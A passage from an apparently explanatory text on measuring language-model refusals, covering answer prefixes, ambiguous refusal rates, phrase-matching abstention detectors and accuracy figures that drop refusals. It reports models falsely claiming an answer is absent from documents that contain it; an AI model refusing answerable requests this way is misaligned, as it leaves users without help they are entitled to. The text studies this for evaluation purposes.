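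The study shows that the base models gave more right answers under these settings, but not that tuning had damaged the ability to retrieve. A prefix is a reasonable way to test for such damage, because it gives both models the same start and leaves the chat model little opportunity to open with a denial. The "NO-RES" rates matter more when deciding which model to trust with incomplete documents, and they favour the chat model.

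### Reading a refusal rate

A high refusal rate is as ambiguous as a low score, because it combines correct refusals with false ones. Without the prefix, the model in the example says it cannot find the answer for 31 percent of the texts that contain it and 96 percent of those that do not. Its refusal rate over the whole test is 63 percent, but that figure would change if a different share of the texts contained the answer.

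The rate also depends on how the evaluator detects refusals. *WildHallucinations* (2024), a test of factual accuracy in long replies, includes code that counts any reply containing "is not mentioned" as an abstention, even if the phrase concerns a minor detail. The code's list of abstention phrases also includes "Unfortunately,", the first word of the Dolores Park reply.

Some multiple-choice tests miss refusals because they compare only the probabilities of the option letters as the first token, so they always record a letter as the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that the results of this method often disagreed with the models' written replies, including on whether the models refused. The mismatch persisted even when the prompt told the models to start with a letter. Nguyen and colleagues report 97.6 percent agreement, but this does not contradict the earlier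 finding because their comparison covered the whole vocabulary, including tokens that begin an abstention.

Some published accuracies leave refusals out. Kim and colleagues discarded refusals and any reasoning replies that ran out of tokens before answering, though a false "none" still counted as an error. Leng and colleagues left out prompts that Gemini's filter had blocked. If the evaluator in the example dropped the 70 denials, the model's accuracy on answerable questions without a prefix would rise from 62 to 90 percent. That is almost the same as the 89 percent with a prefix, but it covers only the questions the model answered without a prefix pushing it to. A reader can recover the 62 percent only if the evaluator also publishes the number of dropped replies.
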